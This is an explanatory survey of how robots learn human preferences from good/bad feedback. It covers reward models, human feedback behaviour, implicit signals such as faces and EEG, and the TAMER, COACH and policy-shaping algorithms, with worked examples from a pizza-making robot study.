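# Learning human preferences from good/bad feedback in interactive robots

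## The hidden preference and the signals a robot can receive

Preference learning in robotics studies how a robot can learn the way a particular person wants a job done. A robot that works beside people is normally given its task in advance, such as fetching a part or assembling a shelf. It is rarely told how close to stand, what to hand over first or how fast to move, because people differ on these preferences and seldom state them. The robot therefore has to estimate them from what the person does. One of the simplest signals a person can give is a reaction of "good" or "bad" to something the robot has just done.

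*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a robot arm and a person make pizza together at a shared worktop. The arm fetches containers of ingredients from a storage area, and the person adds toppings to the base or hands them back. Both have the recipe, such as sauce, cheese, pepperoni, mushrooms and olives, but the robot is not given the person's preferences for how to follow it. One person wants the cheese on before the sauce, while another doesn't care about the order but wants only one container on the worktop at a time.

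Candon and colleagues keep the known part and the hidden part separate by scoring them separately:

R = R_goal + γ · R_pref

The robot can compute the goal term from the recipe, and this term is highest when a topping that belongs on the pizza moves to the worktop or onto the base. The preference term is hidden from the robot, and γ sets its weight relative to the goal term. The two terms are also assumed never to conflict. This is reasonable for pizza, but it would be less so if someone who likes the arm to move slowly needed dinner in ten minutes.

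A more capable robot needs less feedback about skill, but it still needs feedback about preferences. A better gripper drops fewer containers, and nobody has to tell the robot that dropping them is bad. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a PhD student at Yale, points out that some people put cheese on top so that it crisps, while others put it under the toppings so that it melts. Someone who loves cooking may want the robot to do only the dishes, and someone who hates it may want the robot to do everything. Even "the perfect robot" could not know which person it was dealing with. *Pack It My Way* (2026), a study of robots that pack people's belongings, similarly describes human feedback as the route to objectives that a robot cannot infer from the physical scene alone. The distinction between skill and preference also affects how a "bad" should be interpreted. A cook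 may press the same button because the arm fumbled the cheese or because it delivered the cheese too early, and only the second press is about preference.

### Putting a preference into numbers

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) defines the standard robot-learning vocabulary for this. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where each container is and what is already on the pizza. The description is full if, given the state and the robot's action, knowing what happened earlier would not improve a prediction of what happens next. An action is something the robot does in a state, such as placing the broccoli on the worktop. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour, such as one whole delivery of ingredients.

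A reward function is a rule that gives behaviour a score, with higher scores for behaviour the person likes better. The most common form is linear. Someone picks a few measurable properties of the behaviour, called features and written φ, and the person's preference becomes a list of weights, w, with one weight per feature:

r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose there are only two features. The first, φ₁, is 1 if the cheese arrives before the sauce and 0 if it doesn't. The second, φ₂, is the fraction of the time that the worktop holds at most one container. The robot could bring the cheese first but crowd the worktop, which gives φ = (1, 0.2), or bring the sauce first and keep the worktop clear, which gives φ = (0, 0.9). Ana cares mostly about clutter, and her weights are (1, 2). She scores the crowded delivery 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 and the clear one 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Ben cares mostly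 about the cheese, with weights (2, 1), and his scores are 2.2 and 0.9. Both deliveries produce the same pizza, so a robot that had only the recipe would have no grounds for choosing between them, and either choice would give Ana or Ben the delivery they like less.

The real experiment used eight features, six for the order of ingredients and two for how many containers could be out at once. Candon and colleagues gave the robot all eight, so it had to estimate only their weights, which made learning much easier. If a cook minds how loudly the arm puts things down but no feature measures noise, no number of button presses will teach the robot to be quiet. They chose a linear reward because it is easy to interpret, and they leave relaxing the linear form and the predefined features to future work.

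### A model of an imperfect chooser

To get from behaviour back to weights, the robot needs an account of how weights produce behaviour in the first place. It can't assume that Ana always picks what she likes best, since people slip, get distracted and misjudge. The usual answer is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

P(option) = exp(β · r(option)) / sum of exp(β · r) over all the options

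The parameter β, often called the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Ana chooses between the two deliveries above, which score 1.8 and 1.4. At β = 1 she picks the clear worktop with probability exp(1.8) / (exp(1.8) + exp(1.4)), which is about 60%. The probability is 98% at β = 10, 51% at β = 0.1, and 50% at β = 0. Because β appears only multiplied by the reward, doubling all of Ana's weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. A β of 10 therefore means very little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

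Researchers use the Boltzmann formula partly out of habit, as psychologists and economists have used it for decades. But Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also derive it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, assuming only that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. The robot then uses Bayesian updating to infer the weights from the observed choice, assigning more probability to weights that would have made that choice likely.

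Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of people as noisily rational, with unbiased feedback, are too simplistic, and call for more realistic ones. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a Boltzmann model can approximate many known systematic biases if the robot learns β from data, and that setting β too high, which amounts to trusting people too much, is especially damaging. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a fitted β is a single number that can account for how often someone errs but not for the direction of their errors.

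### What counts as feedback

Jeon and colleagues' main point is that the Boltzmann formula applies to nearly anything a person does to a robot, as long as we can say what the person's options were and which robot behaviour each option stands for. Here are the main kinds of feedback in the pizza kitchen.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the person chooses from |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Presses "bad" after the arm sets down the sauce | Two buttons |
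| Comparison | Watches two deliveries and picks the better one | The two trajectories on offer |
| Demonstration | Guides the arm through a whole delivery, by hand or by remote control | Every trajectory the arm could follow |
| Correction | Pushes the arm off its path as it reaches across the worktop | Every push possible at that moment |
| Language | Says "cheese first, please" | Everything they might have said instead |

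Comparisons are the easy case because the options are explicit and each one is already a robot behaviour. In a demonstration nobody lists the options, so the robot assumes that the person searched all the possible trajectories and showed a good one. If that assumption is wrong, the inference will be wrong too. ("Demonstration" here includes a video of the person doing the job with their own hands, which *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (Losey, 2025) lists as a separate kind of input that the robot has to convert into a demonstration.) A correction changes only one point on the arm's path, so the robot has to work out the rest. Jeon and colleagues do this by bending the original trajectory smoothly through the new point while keeping its two ends fixed.

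Binary feedback is harder to model than it looks, because a button press is not a behaviour and has no reward of its own. People reward and punish according to how well the robot did compared with what they expected, so the robot can't simply count "good" as plus one and "bad" as minus one. Jeon and colleagues instead let "good" stand for the trajectory the robot performed and "bad" for the trajectory the person had expected. If Ana expected the clear worktop (1.8) and got the crowded one (1.4), then at β = 1 she presses "good" with probability 40%. Mathematically, this is a comparison between two trajectories, but the robot never sees the one Ana expected, which causes much of the difficulty of learning from good/bad feedback.

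Terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "binary feedback" for a good or bad label on a single stretch of movement, while *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses "binary human feedback" for a choice between two. Both groups trace their approach to the same 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used comparisons. "Binary preference" is also ambiguous, because Torne and colleagues use it for a comparison, while the "binary preference labels" of Kim and colleagues are good or bad labels. Below, "binary feedback" always means a good or bad label on one behaviour, and "comparison" means a choice between two.

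The two signals carry different information. In the model that Kim and colleagues use, the probability of a "good" verdict depends on the score of the one behaviour being judged, and a score of zero means fifty-fifty. In the comparison model, the probability of preferring one behaviour depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the comparisons unchanged but turn nearly every verdict near the old borderline into "good". A verdict can therefore tell the robot whether a behaviour is acceptable, while a comparison between two bad deliveries only shows which is less bad.

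The signals in the table can also be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is anything a person does to teach the robot, and a button press is the clearest example. Implicit feedback is anything that reveals a preference without being meant to, such as a frown, a scratch of the head, or setting aside a container that the robot has just handed over. In the pizza study, the implicit signal is the cook's own work. Candon and colleagues assume that the same weights govern what the person does and what the person wants from the robot, so a cook who reaches for the cheese first also reveals how the robot should make its deliveries.

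People give many implicit signals without extra effort, but somebody has to interpret them. Candon told Robohub about a woman who was playing a version of Space Invaders alongside a robot and suddenly looked confused and upset. She had just lost her first life in the game, but out of context her reaction would look like a complaint about the robot. Language doesn't fit neatly into either the explicit or the implicit category, since "good job, robot" can be sincere or sarcastic and only the tone tells them apart.

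### Why settle for so little

The main reason to teach a robot with two buttons is that richer methods demand a lot of the person teaching. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting a general-purpose robot model to a new task usually takes hundreds of good demonstrations, most of them given by remote control, and that this is slow, costly and out of reach for people without training. Many demonstrations are also worse than what the person wants, because robot arms have many joints and are hard to steer.

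Comparisons don't require people to steer the robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared workload ratings for comparison questions with ratings from an earlier study of demonstrations. The comparison questions removed the physical effort of moving the arm by hand, and there was no evidence that they took extra mental effort. But comparisons take time, because the person has to watch the options before answering. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), where 25 people designed signals for a robot, one preference query took 27 seconds on average. Rating something the robot was going to do anyway as good or bad adds only the moment it takes to press a button, and requires no skill beyond knowing what one likes.

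Good/bad feedback also seems to take little mental effort. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons had 144 people try four kinds of feedback, half of them on a simulated lunar lander and half on image captions. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was among the least mentally demanding, and picking out the best part of a behaviour was the most. Demonstrations did just as well as thumbs, but people gave them by flying the lander with four keys or typing a caption. Neither is much like steering a robot arm, so the result may not apply there.

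Much of the research on robot learning gives the person no task except teaching, but someone making dinner also has to pay attention to the cooking. Candon and colleagues consider a full-time teacher impractical in real collaborations and warn that demanding constant feedback leads to frustration, so they let the 21 people who cooked with their robot decide whether to give feedback by pressing a button.

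A good/bad press carries less information than a demonstration. A press has two possible values, while a lander demonstration of only ten steps, with four keys to choose from at each step, has about a million. Most of those million are useless flights, so the comparison overstates the gap, but the gap is real. Bıyık warns that light feedback conveys so little at a time that a robot may need many more rounds of it than it would need demonstrations, which is also impractical. Candon says in the Robohub interview that if you are still telling the robot after three days that the blankets go on the couch and not the chair, you will stop using it.

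Whether two buttons are a good tradeoff depends on whether a series of good/bad verdicts can reveal a person's weights at all, and how many verdicts that takes. It also depends on how much sooner the robot would learn the weights if the person sometimes gave a comparison, demonstration, correction or explanation.

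## How people give positive and negative reactions

How often people judge a robot depends a lot on what else they have to do. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), 72 people each played Space Invaders on a team with a Nao, a small humanoid robot that sat beside them. Each player steered a spaceship and shot at descending rows of enemies. The human could also judge the robot by pressing the up arrow for "good job" or the down arrow for "bad job". The experimenter explained that the robot could already play but hadn't learned how to be a good teammate, and that the presses would be used to improve later robots and wouldn't change this one during the session.

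Candon (2026) gives the full results in the dissertation *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*. Players averaged 8 presses a minute, but the median was only 4, or around six presses in a typical game of about a minute and a half. Individual rates ranged from zero to 160 a minute. A spaceship moves and fires many times between presses, so nearly all of its actions get no feedback. Candon told Robohub that people gave so little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. When a player presses nothing, the robot can't tell whether they approved, had no opinion or were busy dodging a bullet.

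### Asking for more feedback

The Nao study tested whether the robot could get more presses by asking for them. In the third and fourth of six games, the robot's ship began crossing to the player's side of the screen to help. Half the players heard a reminder to give feedback just before the first crossing, and the other half just after it. Some players heard "Remember to give feedback so I am a better player!", while for others the reminder ended with "so we are a better team!"

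Reminders worked better before the new behaviour than after it. In the ten seconds after a reminder, players pressed 22 times a minute if it was early and 12 times a minute if it was late. Players might have pressed more at the earlier point in the game even without a reminder, so Candon also compared the same ten seconds of play with and without one. The rates were 22 and 7 a minute. The next press came about three seconds after an early reminder and six seconds after a late one. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would respond faster once they had seen something to judge. They suspect the early reminder drew attention to the new behaviour, whereas players had nothing new to look at after the late one.

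The effect was short-lived. Over whole games, neither timing nor wording made a significant difference, and people pressed less after the second reminder than after the first (14 times a minute against 20). The two timing groups also pressed at different rates in the first two games, before anyone had heard a reminder. The researchers adjusted for this difference using other measures, such as how much each person pressed in the tutorial, but it still makes the size of the effect less trustworthy than its direction.

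Saying "we" did not increase the number of presses, but it led players to rate their feedback as more helpful (5.7 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and the robot as less annoying (1.8 against 2.4). Candon suggests that people who think their feedback is worthwhile may keep giving it over longer interactions, but the 35-minute sessions were too short to test this.

Asking people for ratings may put them off less than researchers fear. In *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots*, Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues (2024) studied 24 people over at least five 20-minute sessions with a robot that chose entertainment for them. For one group, the robot asked for a rating from 0 to 5 after every activity. For another, it estimated the rating from how the person had interacted, and for the third it combined the two. The researchers did not find that asking left time for fewer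 activities, although they had expected it to. The combined ratings came closest to the preferences people had stated at the start. With about eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of asking.

Reminders can't fix the delay between an action and the feedback on it. A person has to notice what the robot did, judge it and find the button, and by then the robot may be doing something else. If the pizza arm sets down the sauce and turns straight to the mushrooms, it can mistake a "bad" meant for the sauce as feedback on the mushrooms.

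### What people mean by "good" and "bad"

Some feedback comes before the action it refers to, because people also use feedback to tell the robot what to do next. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports this from a study in which 18 people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Players could use a mouse to send a score between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to attach the score to it. Sophie used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to reward. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a reward refers to the current situation or the action just taken.

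Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl on a shelf, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used. The instructions had described these messages as feedback and had said that players could not tell Sophie what to do, but some players used rewards to do so anyway because they were the only means they had. The algorithm couldn't distinguish these hints from other rewards, so it credited them to the current situation. Many players eventually noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped.

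People also praise more than they blame. On average, 70% of the rewards to Sophie were positive. Most players gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's improvement does not fully explain the pattern. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

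In the Nao study the share of positive presses was even higher, at 84%. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because the Nao was good at the game and may have earned the praise. When asked why they had pressed, 83% of players ticked a reason about the robot trying to help, 56% ticked one about it not helping, and only 11% said they had responded to it losing a life. Four players wrote that they had praised the robot for doing better than they were. Their standard was their own performance, so the same robot behaviour could earn a "good" from a struggling player and nothing from an expert. (Verdicts can also depend on how well the robot has been behaving lately, which some learning algorithms take into account.)

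When people praise too often, each "good" is less informative. Suppose Ana presses "good" for 95% of the deliveries she likes and, out of politeness, for 60% of those she dislikes, and "bad" for the rest. If the robot starts with even odds, a "good" raises the probability that she liked the delivery to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. A "bad" raises the probability that she disliked it to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. A robot that treated the two buttons as equally informative would give too much weight to praise and too little to complaints.

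Findings differ on whether people give less feedback as an interaction goes on. Candon and colleagues cite earlier findings that they do, and that they tend to stop once they are satisfied. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the same, but their players gave more and more rewards over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, players said they had realised at some point that their feedback was helping. The situations may explain the difference. Sophie's teachers had no other task and could watch the robot learn, whereas a cook making a pizza has less time to teach, and less reason to once the deliveries are good enough.

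In reinforcement learning, a reward is something the learner tries to collect, like a biscuit. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with the idea that a reward is a message meaning "that was correct". The two ideas often predict the same behaviour, but their predictions differ when a learner can repeat a loop of actions.

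Their example is a dog whose owner wants it to walk along a garden path into the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. Suppose the dog starts two steps from the door, gets nothing for a step back, and values a biscuit one step later at 90% of a biscuit now. Walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 biscuits. Stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3. A dog that only wants biscuits will therefore never go inside, while a dog that treats the biscuits as messages will work out where its owner wants it to go. An owner who thought of biscuits as incentives would fix this by rewarding the dog only when it arrives or by punishing steps back.

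Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments with virtual dogs. In the first, people judged individual actions. In the second, they taught a dog programmed to improve over time. In the third, they taught dogs that actually learned, some by collecting rewards and some by reading them as messages. In all three, people showed a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as messages. Two earlier experiments, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had suggested the same. The four experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found something similar for blame, since people expected a harmless punishment that carried a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and pressing a "bad" button is a nearly harmless punishment.

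This matters for how a robot should interpret its two feedback buttons. A pizza arm that tried to maximise "good" presses might learn to put the cheese down, take it away and put it down again. Ho and colleagues instead model a learner that treats feedback as messages and infers which intended behaviour would make the whole history of rewards and punishments most likely. A robot can use the same Bayesian reasoning to infer preference weights from choices.

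### Speech, faces and gaze

People also react by speaking. Some of the Nao players talked during the game although nobody had asked them to. Speech comes naturally and leaves the hands free, but the robot has to separate comments about itself from everything else a person says.

A robot can combine speech with other signals. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a system that detects robot errors from facial movements, speech, the user's feedback and the error's context. In a study with 28 people, it detected errors faster than a system that reacted only after the fact, and people liked it better. Still, errors are probably easier to detect than preferences. Nearly everyone reacts to a dropped container, but cooks differ on whether the cheese should arrive before the sauce.

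For *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited 360 people to play Space Invaders online with a computer-controlled partner while a webcam recorded their faces. They excluded people who withdrew, had a poor connection or provided too little webcam footage, which left 194. Each person played two games. In one, the partner came over to help while it still had enemies on its own side, and in the other it came only after clearing them. Afterwards 60% preferred the late help, 26% preferred the early help and 14% had no preference.

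The researchers then tried to predict each person's answer. A program called OpenFace estimated head position, gaze direction and the strength of 17 facial movements in every video frame, and they summarised these as 59 numbers per game. They trained four standard prediction methods on data from 193 people, tested them on the one person left out, and repeated this until each person had been left out once. The table shows the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lowered both by predicting an answer wrongly and by missing it when it was given. Guessing scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

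| Prediction method | Survey answers only | Survey and nonverbal data | Survey, nonverbal data and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

"Context" here means records of the game, facts about the player such as personality and gaming habits, or both. Adding facial and gaze data raised the scores of three of the four methods, but only by 0.03 to 0.06. These gains may be overstated because each score is the best from several ways of preparing the data. The facial data was prepared in many more ways than the survey answers, so the models that used it had more chances to score well by luck. In the random forest that used all the data, the most useful facial information came mainly from blinks, raised brows and lip movements, not from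 gaze.

The survey answers, which included how much the person had liked the partner's behaviour in each game, also contributed most to the predictions. A robot that already had those answers would hardly need to read the person's face. Candon told Robohub that the team could predict preferences "decently well" from facial reactions, gaze and head orientation, but every published model also used the survey, so the study doesn't show how well faces alone predict preferences.

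The player who looked upset because she had lost a life was in this study. Candon thinks a robot should filter out reactions like hers, which requires keeping track of what is happening to the person as well as what the robot itself is doing. From this experience, Candon also concluded that learning from implicit feedback alone was too hard and that robots should combine it with button presses.

Faces are easier to interpret when the person is only watching. EMPATHIC, a 2021 framework for learning tasks from implicit feedback, got Candon interested in the subject. The people in its dataset watched agents do a task badly but did not take part, so a grimace was probably about the agent rather than their own performance. Even then, the meaning of a reaction isn't obvious. Candon and colleagues note earlier findings that people sometimes smile when a robot makes a mistake, and that they give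 fewer nonverbal signals to a robot when no other people are around.

Reactions may also fade with familiarity. Candon analysed the faces of the Nao players and found that they moved less during the robot's visits in the last two games than in the middle two. The robot had also changed how it helped by then, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. But faces also moved less on the last visit of the fourth game than on the first visit of the third, even though the robot used the same strategy on both visits. In a second dataset, a robot photographer took six pictures each of 40 people. Their expressions also weakened slightly over the session, although they became stronger in the run-up to each photo. The trend was weak, but if it holds up, a robot that learned in the first ten minutes what displeasure looks like could later mistake a bored face for a satisfied one.

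### Signals from the brain

A brain recording could in principle avoid both the effort of pressing a button and the ambiguity of a facial expression. When people notice an error, including someone else's, their brains involuntarily produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this response into a reward. They used existing recordings from 12 people who had worn 32 electrodes while watching a real robot do things they didn't expect. They cut the recordings into two-second pieces and trained a small neural network to estimate the probability, p, that a piece contained an error response. They tested the network on each person after training it on the other eleven. Its accuracy was between 70% and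 90% for most people, but barely better than chance for some.

The reward was then simply

r = 1 − p

so a moment with a 20% probability of an error response earned 0.8. Using the probability instead of a yes-or-no decision means that a doubtful signal has a smaller effect. It also means that the robot gets a reward whenever the brain fails to object, which treats indifference as approval.

Kim, Shin and Lee used this reward to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. They compared three versions. The sparse version rewarded the arm only for finishing the task and penalised it for collisions. The dense version added a programmed reward for staying close to an ideal path. The brain-signal version combined the decoded reward with programmed rewards and penalties for events such as success and collisions. In the last third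 of training, the arm succeeded in 0% of attempts with sparse rewards, 39% with brain signals and 54% with dense rewards.

Brain signals were clearly better than sparse rewards. The researchers also call them comparable to dense rewards, but that is harder to judge. The 15-percentage-point gap between the two is large, but success varied so much (with standard deviations of around 40 points) that the gap could be partly chance. The arm trained on brain signals strayed from the ideal path about as little as the arm trained on dense rewards, but its routes were no more direct than those of the arm trained on sparse rewards. Giving the brain signal more weight improved learning, and the heaviest weight the researchers tried worked best.

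An accuracy of 80% is also less impressive when errors are rare. Suppose one robot action in ten is wrong and the decoder is right 80% of the time, whether or not there was an error. Out of 100 actions, it will correctly flag 8 of the 10 errors but also flag 18 of the 90 good actions, so only about 31% of the actions it flags will be errors. The arm averaged out this kind of noise over 150,000 steps of simulated training, but nobody will watch a real robot for that long.

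More importantly, nobody watched the simulated arm. The training replayed recordings of people reacting to a different robot, and the researchers, not the 12 people, chose the ideal path. The experiment therefore shows that an arm can learn from a reward as noisy as a real brain decoder's output, but not that the decoder can pick up one person's preferences. A cook's brain may well respond when the arm drops the cheese, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would respond the same way when the arm merely delivers the cheese too early.

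## Learning which actions earn approval

A robot can use good/bad feedback to learn which actions get a "good" in which situations, and then take those actions. It doesn't have to work out what the person wants. The resulting rule, which gives the robot an action for every situation, is called a policy. A policy can have the arm bring the cheese before the sauce without representing whether the cook cares about order, clutter or noise. The main methods of this kind date from 2008 to 2017, and newer work builds on them.

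### Predicting the next press

*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) is based on the idea that a person who judges an action has already thought about its consequences. If so, the robot doesn't need to add up future rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and can treat each press as a label on what it has just done. This also solves the problem of the dog that stepped back and forth forever to collect biscuits. A dog running TAMER considers only the feedback it expects for its next step, so when it is one step from the door, it goes in.

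*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the full procedure. Suppose the pizza arm sets down the sauce and starts reaching for the mushrooms, and 0.4 seconds later Ana presses "bad".

1. The robot turns the press into a number, here −1. If Ana presses nothing, the robot skips the update, because she may not be paying attention or may have stopped teaching altogether.
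2. The robot spreads the press over its recent actions. Say it assumes that people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. The sauce fills two-thirds of that period and the mushrooms one-third, so they get two-thirds and one-third of the credit.
3. The robot updates its model of Ana's feedback. It compares the press with what it had predicted and shifts its predictions by the error, times the credit, times a step size. If it had predicted 0 for both actions, the error is −1. With a step size of 0.3, its prediction falls to −0.2 for the sauce and −0.1 for the mushrooms.
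4. The robot takes the action with the highest prediction. The next time it faces this choice, anything it hasn't tried still scores 0 and beats both.

The mushrooms' score drops a little, although Ana had no complaint about them. Later feedback will correct this unless the arm always reaches for the mushrooms straight after the sauce. The last step also means the robot doesn't need to experiment at random, since a "bad" is enough to make it try something else.

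The early tests used games. In 2009, nine people trained a Tetris program and 19 trained a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. The trained Tetris programs cleared about 66 lines by their third game, while one of the better self-taught programs had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other self-taught programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so human feedback made learning faster but did not produce the best players. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a deep neural network to predict the feedback. Trainers taught it the Atari game Bowling in only 15 minutes, and most of the trained programs outscored their trainers. Feedback therefore has an advantage over demonstrations, because people can evidently recognise good bowling without being able to do it.

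### Training a physical robot

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes using TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled social robot. Nexi sensed only the distance and angle to an object that the trainer could move. It could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still, and it learned about the task only from two buttons worth +1 and −1. The trainer taught it five behaviours, one at a time.

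| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Minutes of active training | Minutes in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
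| Magnetic control | Move away when the object comes up behind it | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Someone who preferred a conversational distance of four feet could presumably have taught Nexi that with the same two buttons and the same program.

These times exclude failed sessions. Nearly all the failures happened because the trainer and the robot were responding to different events. The most common cause was that the object left the range of the tracking cameras, so Nexi acted on its last known position while the trainer judged Nexi by the object's actual position. Nexi also took a moment to start moving after choosing an action, so some feedback was credited to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues added an alarm for when tracking was lost, and made each action last at least 1.5 seconds to address the delay. The trainer taught "go to" before the alarm was added and with half a day less practice, so its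 27 minutes don't mean that it was the hardest behaviour to teach.

The study shows that two buttons can be enough to teach a robot several behaviours. Its only trainer was Knox, who had helped invent the algorithm, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary cook could do the same in ten minutes.

### Better than usual

TAMER works best if the same action in the same situation always earns the same feedback. Knox and Stone (2008) doubted that trainers are this consistent, because they expect more as the learner improves, and recommended models that give recent feedback more weight. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether trainers' feedback is consistent.

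In one experiment, people online were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. After each step, they set a slider from −50 (a scolding or a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog was following a script. In its first two runs it was bad (it walked over the green squares), alright (it avoided them but took a detour) or good (it took the best route). In the third run, every dog took the detour. The average feedback for the first step of that run depended on how the dog had behaved before: +10 if it had been bad, −18 if it had been alright and −11 if it had been good.

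MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is how well things turn out if the robot takes action a in situation s, and V is how well they turn out on average if it behaves as it usually does. Ana scored the clear worktop 1.8 and the crowded one 1.4. If the arm always crowds the worktop, a clear delivery has an advantage of 1.8 − 1.4 = +0.4. If it crowds the worktop half the time, V is 1.6 and the advantage falls to +0.2. Once the arm always keeps the worktop clear, the advantage is zero, which would explain why people stop praising a robot for things it does reliably. So a robot shouldn't take fading praise as a sign that its behaviour has got worse.

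Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback f straight into the rule for changing the policy:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

The numbers θ define the policy, π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the change. "Good" feedback makes the action more likely, and "bad" feedback makes it less likely. If people's feedback is the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

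The dog experiment supports this only partly. A third "alright" run after two others is as good as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve. The Nao players who praised the robot for outplaying them were using a different standard. Feedback clearly depends on what people expect, which isn't always the robot's own average.

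One of the researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The behaviours included following a ball and travelling back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to train, although the robot was choosing an action every 33 milliseconds. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In the back-and-forth task, the robot drifted off course because learning about the cylinder had made TAMER lose some of what it had learned about the ball. The other behaviour required the trainer to reward a long run of past actions at once, which TAMER doesn't allow.

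TAMER forgets because weaker praise than it predicted lowers its prediction for the action. Suppose one burst of presses has taught it to predict +10 for staying near the ball, and another has taught it to predict +5 for driving towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stays, and the trainer presses "good" once. This feedback is only +1, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying. If the prediction drops below 5, the praise causes the robot to leave the ball and drive towards the cylinder. MacGlashan and colleagues could consistently produce this effect with the real robot. COACH doesn't have the problem, since any "good" strengthens the action.

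COACH handles reaction time more crudely than TAMER, by assigning each press to whatever the robot was doing a fixed time earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues used a delay of 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, found that just over a second worked for its task and trainers. Somebody has to tune the delay for each new trainer and task.

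### Counting votes for an action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, don't turn presses into rewards at all. They treat each one as a vote on whether an action was right, and assume that a vote is correct with probability C. If the robot starts with even odds, each "good" multiplies the odds that the action is right by C / (1 − C), and each "bad" divides them by the same amount. One "good" and one "bad" cancel out, so all that matters is n, the number of "good" votes minus the number of "bad" ones:

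P(action is right) = Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + (1 − C)ⁿ)

If Ana's presses are correct 80% of the time, each "good" press in excess of the "bad" ones multiplies the odds that the action is right by four. Starting from even odds, one extra "good" makes the action 80% likely to be right, and three make it 98% likely. If her presses are correct only 55% of the time, three make it just 65% likely, and at 50% her presses provide no information. A robot that also learns from another source, such as a game score, multiplies the two sets of probabilities.

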